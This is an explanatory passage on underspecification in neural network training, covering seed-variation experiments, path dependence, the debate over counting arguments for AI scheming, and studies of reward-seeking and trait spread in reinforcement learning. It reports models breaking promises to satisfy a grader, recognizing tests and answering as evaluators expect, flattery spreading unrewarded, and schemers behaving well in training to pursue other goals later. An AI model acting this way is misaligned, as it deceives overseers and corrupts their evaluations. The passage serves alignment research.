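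They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They then took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

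| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 ResNets would typically differ in accuracy by about 11 points on pixelated images and half a point on ordinary ones. The correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on corrupted ones was too weak to distinguish from zero, so picking the run with the best ordinary score gives a developer little or no help in finding one that does well on pixelated images.

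Networks with equal accuracy can give different answers even on ordinary images. On average, two of the ResNets disagreed on 16% of these images. If their errors were independent, one would be right and the other wrong on about 37%, so the networks share many of their mistakes. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51% of the images. So although a training procedure's accuracy on familiar data is very predictable, the answer a trained network will give to a particular familiar image is less predictable, and its answer to an unfamiliar kind of image is much less predictable.

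A network can also fail on unfamiliar data because the training data favoured the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks help to predict cancer in the training data, so the most accurate network uses them, and we expect networks trained from different seeds to fail in the same way once the marks are gone. If the networks instead behave differently from one another on new data, that suggests the training data fit more than one rule.

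The same thing can happen in a model with only two parameters. In a standard model of an epidemic, $\beta$ is the rate at which each infected person infects others at the start, and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case numbers grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. If the data show growth of 0.2 per day, then $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ fits, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 30% in the first case and 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which they started, much as the two-pixel model kept the difference between its starting weights. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would help to choose between the fits, whereas more precise early case counts would not.

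The team found similar effects in systems designed for practical use. They fine-tuned ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random initialization at the fine-tuning stage. Accuracy varied more between the ten on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test set ($p = 0.007$). The evidence from ten skin-disease classifiers is weaker. Their accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain on one of four skin types ($p = 0.03$), but four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time.

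For language, they trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences in which grammar determines the answer but the pronoun's gender might suggest a different one. The correlation between a model's gender associations on these sentences and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Part of this variation came from the random seed used in the original training, so fine-tuning on the same task had not removed the earlier differences.

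Comparing runs with different seeds gives only a lower limit on how much the data leave undecided. The two-pixel model always ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$ when it starts from zero, so repeated runs would show no variation, although infinitely many other weights fit its training example. Agreement between runs may come from the data or from a bias that all the runs share.

### Path dependence

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as intended, use the term *path dependence* for how much a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training. If path dependence is high, a small change, such as a new random seed or a different early phase, can change how the final model generalizes. If it is low, many training routes lead to the same behaviour, which one could in principle predict without following training step by step.

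One possible cause is that whatever a network learns first removes the error that would have taught it something else. Suppose a linear model has to tell cows from camels using two features, the animal's shape and the background. In the training pictures every cow (label 1) stands on grass and every camel (label −1) on sand. Both features are 1 for cows and −1 for camels, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. If an earlier phase has already raised one weight to 0.9, gradient descent divides the remaining 0.1 equally between them. A cow on sand has shape 1 and background −1, which gives the following predictions:

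| Training | Weights for shape and background | Prediction for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|
| Background learned first | 0.05 and 0.95 | −0.9 (camel) |
| Shape learned first | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.9 (cow) |
| Either order, then long training with weak weight decay | About 0.5 and 0.5 | About 0 |
| Either order, with a cow on sand added to the training set | 1 and 0 | 1 (cow) |

Weight decay removes path dependence but not ambiguity. The final model no longer depends on which feature came first, but every run gives an equally ambiguous answer for cows on sand. The extra picture removes the ambiguity, because the model can fit it only by putting zero weight on the background.

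The image classifiers in these experiments showed both high and low path dependence. The random-label start did lasting damage under plain SGD, but none when training also used momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. Path dependence therefore varies with the training procedure and the behaviour measured, so it makes little sense to ask whether neural networks in general have it.

Evidence on path dependence from other systems is mixed too. In reinforcement learning, runs with different seeds often end in quite different behaviour. Research on transfer learning has described "ossification", in which pretraining leaves a network less able to adapt to new data. However, language models of many sizes develop induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the last time, at around the same point in training. Grokking also counts against strong path dependence,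 since a network can replace a memorizing solution with one that generalizes long after it has fitted the data.

Low path dependence is harder to establish than high path dependence. One stress test on which two runs differ is enough to show that the path matters for the behaviour it tests. To show that the path doesn't matter for any behaviour, researchers would have to compare the runs on practically all inputs.

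Whether early traits persist through training affects how developers should check their models. If early traits persist, a test halfway through training gives some evidence about the finished model, and a correction made at that stage may last. But a second laboratory that copies the training procedure with small changes could get a different result. If later training erases early traits, such copies should behave more alike, but a good test result halfway through is much weaker evidence about the finished model.

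### The dispute over counting arguments

Alignment researchers disagree about whether the sheer number of bad solutions makes a bad outcome likely. The dispute is about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote the argument from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. In its strict form it has three steps:

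1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals, because high reward now serves nearly all of them.
3. More schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith relies more on what he calls the hazy version. He argues only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason why training would avoid it. He admits this argument is "not especially principled".

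Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks always overfit, meaning that they fit the training data and fail on everything else. More networks overfit than generalize, because a network that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, while one that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible sums. The network generalized, even though only roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of the functions that fit the 992 problems is right on at least half of the rest.

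Belrose and Pope use the poisoned swiss-roll networks of Huang's team to show that real networks can represent the bad functions. In their view, both counting arguments fail because both rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we know no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, if we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half.

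Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that the overfitting argument gives every function equal weight, when it should weight each function by the number of algorithms or parameter settings that produce it. A simple function has far more of these because it leaves more of the network free to vary.

Suppose a program has 100 bits. A general rule that takes 20 bits leaves 80 free, so $2^{80}$ programs compute it. A bad solution that takes 60 bits leaves 40 free, so $2^{40}$ programs compute it. The rule has about a trillion times as many programs as any one bad solution. If there were a billion different bad solutions, the rule's programs would still outnumber all of theirs together by about 1,000 to 1, but if there were a thousand trillion, theirs would outnumber the rule's. Counting programs is therefore compatible with generalization, but the result depends on how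 many bad solutions there are and how many bits each has to specify.

Belrose answered that training does not search over programs of different lengths, since a network's size and running time are fixed. He argued that the right weighting is the distribution from which practitioners draw the initial parameters. Hubinger accepted counting parameter settings but doubted that anyone understands the parameter space well enough to do it. He also did not claim to have proved that deception is likely. Both reject giving every function equal weight, and they disagree mainly about what a better weighting would imply for scheming.

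Bad global minima support part of each position. They exist in enormous numbers, yet ordinary training doesn't find them, so their number alone predicts little, which defeats the strict argument as it stands. But the Guess and Check experiments drew parameters at random and usually got networks that did better than chance. Counting parameter settings therefore does not predict the overfitting in the parody, which supports Hubinger's objection. The random-label result limits both positions, because plain SGD reached a much worse network on the same data from that start, and any weighting that leaves out the starting point would miss this.

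The analogy between overfitting and scheming is also seriously limited. An overfitted network performs poorly on held-out data from the training source, but a schemer would perform well on such data as part of its strategy. The success of neural networks on ordinary test sets is therefore strong evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't distinguish a schemer from a model with the intended goals.

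As further evidence that networks generalize, Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on somewhat different data across many tasks and models. This is compatible with the results of D'Amour and colleagues. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar images will usually beat one with 60% on unfamiliar images too, but among 50 models that all score about 76% on familiar images, that score is almost useless for predicting which will do best on unfamiliar ones. The question of scheming is closer to the second case, because it concerns models with nearly equal scores.

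The two also argue against scheming without counting. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. They also deny that a model contains a separate goal that training fills in more or less at random. They think a goal is a description of patterns in behaviour, so we should predict behaviour from the training data instead of counting goals. This weakens arguments that treat goals as interchangeable parts, but they acknowledge that it leaves open which patterns will continue in situations unlike those in training. They still put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%, which seems far more confident than this evidence justifies.

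Carlsmith replied that he welcomed closer scrutiny of the theoretical arguments and saw empirical work as the most promising source of evidence. His hazy argument holds up better than the strict one when compared with overfitting. It assigns substantial weight to scheming only if there is no further reason to expect otherwise, and for overfitting, years of experiments provide that reason. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) includes the same condition in its general form of such arguments. Most of the disagreement is about whether we have a comparable reason to expect that training avoids scheming.

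A commenter on the essay points to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run right and ignored the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels fixed this, although an enormous number of strange rules also fitted the new levels. Another commenter replies that a capable enough schemer would give the right answers on the added examples too, whatever its goal. More varied data can eliminate a rule that sometimes fails in training, but not one that adapts to whatever the training rewards.

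### Two aims with the same reward

Developers train a modern language model in stages. It first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and finally goes through reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if a grader, usually an automatic process, scores them highly. This last stage has no fixed set of correct labels, so bad global minima in the strict sense don't arise there. The nearest equivalent is a model that earns high reward by following a rule its developers did not intend.

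Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study one such rule, which is to do whatever the grader rewards. It leads to the same behaviour as following the developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To separate the two, the team changed the information that the model had about the grader:

1. They produced two sets of documents in the style of ordinary training text. According to one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.
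2. They fine-tuned one copy of the same model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task, in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

When the documents say that the leadership prefers finishing the task, a model that follows its developers should break the promise more often, and a model that follows the grader should break it less often. The researchers tested two stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

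| Stage of the o3 run | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing (%) | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed preference more on trivial matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. When the documents put users in conflict with developers and left the grader out, the results changed comparatively little over the run. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

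These results show that two aims can look the same during training and still lead to very different actions elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training reaches several outcomes, because the early and late versions come from the same run and differ in how much training they had. Fine-tuning on either set of documents also had a side effect. It made the early version break far fewer promises than before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty in general.

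The finding may not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its data, its earlier training and its reinforcement learning, so the result can't show which difference mattered. It is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model follow the grader.

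### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Several groups have borrowed equations from evolutionary biology to predict which behaviours will become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation. Let $s$ be 1 for responses that have some trait and 0 for the others, let $T_t$ be the trait's frequency at step $t$, and let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which that step multiplies a response's probability. If the trait of each response stays fixed, then

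$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

Suppose 20% of a model's responses flatter the user. The grader checks only whether the answer is correct, but the flattering responses happen to be correct more often. If one training step multiplies the probability of the flattering responses by 1.5 on average and the probability of the others by 0.875, flattery rises from 20% to 30% of responses, even though nobody rewarded it. The paper's simulations keep the rewards fixed and vary how the trait is spread over the responses. The reward curve is the same in every simulation but the trait's curve is not, so a developer who watched only the reward could not tell the simulations apart.

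If every response earns the same reward, training doesn't favour any of them, so on average a trait's frequency doesn't change. In the same way, when a network fits its training data exactly, the gradient is zero and the network keeps whatever remains from its initialization. Likewise, if two aims always earn equal reward, which one prevails depends on how common each was at the start and on any side effects of training.

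The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the start matters. Behaviour after supervised fine-tuning did predict behaviour after reinforcement learning, but the frequency of some behaviours changed dramatically in between. The predictions became more accurate with a simple equation for the change that each batch of training produces:

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A.$$

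Here $\pi$ is how common the behaviour already is, $\bar A$ is its advantage in reward, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The researchers fitted this constant on one run and compared the predictions with results from 318 runs. The equation predicted, from measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, whether a given misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions.

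Because the push on a behaviour depends on the product $\pi\bar A$, a common behaviour with a small advantage can initially gain on a rare one with a large advantage. A behaviour in 10% of responses with an advantage of 0.1 gets ten times the push of one in 0.1% of responses with an advantage of 1. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this tendency "rich-get-richer dynamics" and also treats the model's state before reinforcement learning as an important influence on the outcome.

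*Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in one environment earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it in every environment. Suppose training includes 1,000 successes, each success raises a strategy's weight by 1%, and each environment's trick starts with 10,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. In a single environment, both strategies grow equally and the trick keeps its lead. With 100 environments, each trick succeeds only 10 times and its weight grows by about 10%. Reward-seeking succeeds 1,000 times and grows about 21,000-fold, which leaves it with nearly twice the weight of each trick.

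In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough diversity can make up for a very low initial probability of reward-seeking. Reward-seeking can succeed in every environment, but so can following the user's instructions, as long as the grader rewards it. More diversity should therefore remove narrow rules, as it did in the coin game, but not determine which of two general rules a model learns when both succeed everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a general framework for measuring which pressures in real training make a trait more common.

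### From image classifiers to language models

If two rules agree on all the training data, a perfect score can't show which of them a model follows, whatever the model's size. This applies to language models too, but we can't estimate how often a language model will break a promise from the accuracy that ResNet-18 lost after the random-label start.

The starting point probably matters for language models too, and it may matter more than it does for image classifiers. An image classifier usually starts from random weights, which rarely lead to a bad minimum, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from text, including many ways to behave badly. It is therefore closer to warm starting, or even to the random-label start, than to training from scratch. The image experiments suggest that small steps and a quick fit preserve traits from the earlier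 phase, while larger steps and weight decay can erase them. Whether larger steps and weight decay also erase unwanted traits in language models needs to be tested separately, and they could erase wanted traits too.

The two cases differ most in how researchers can detect a failure. A bad global minimum shows up on the first batch of new images from the same source. A language model that follows the grader would pass the equivalent test, so researchers have to create situations in which the two aims conflict. Even these situations can mislead researchers. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognized such a conflict as a test and chose the answer they expected evaluators to approve of. Partly for this reason, the team used fine-tuning to change the model's information about the grader's preference instead of stating that preference in the prompt.

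Researchers could test more directly whether ordinary training leaves a language model's aims undecided by combining the methods of D'Amour's and Højmark's teams. They could run reinforcement learning several times from the same starting model, changing only the seed, and then measure how strongly each resulting model follows the grader. If models with equal reward differed widely on this measure, the training would be underspecified in a way that matters for safety. If the models were all similar, the next step would be to change the starting model, since the similarity may only reflect what the runs had in common.
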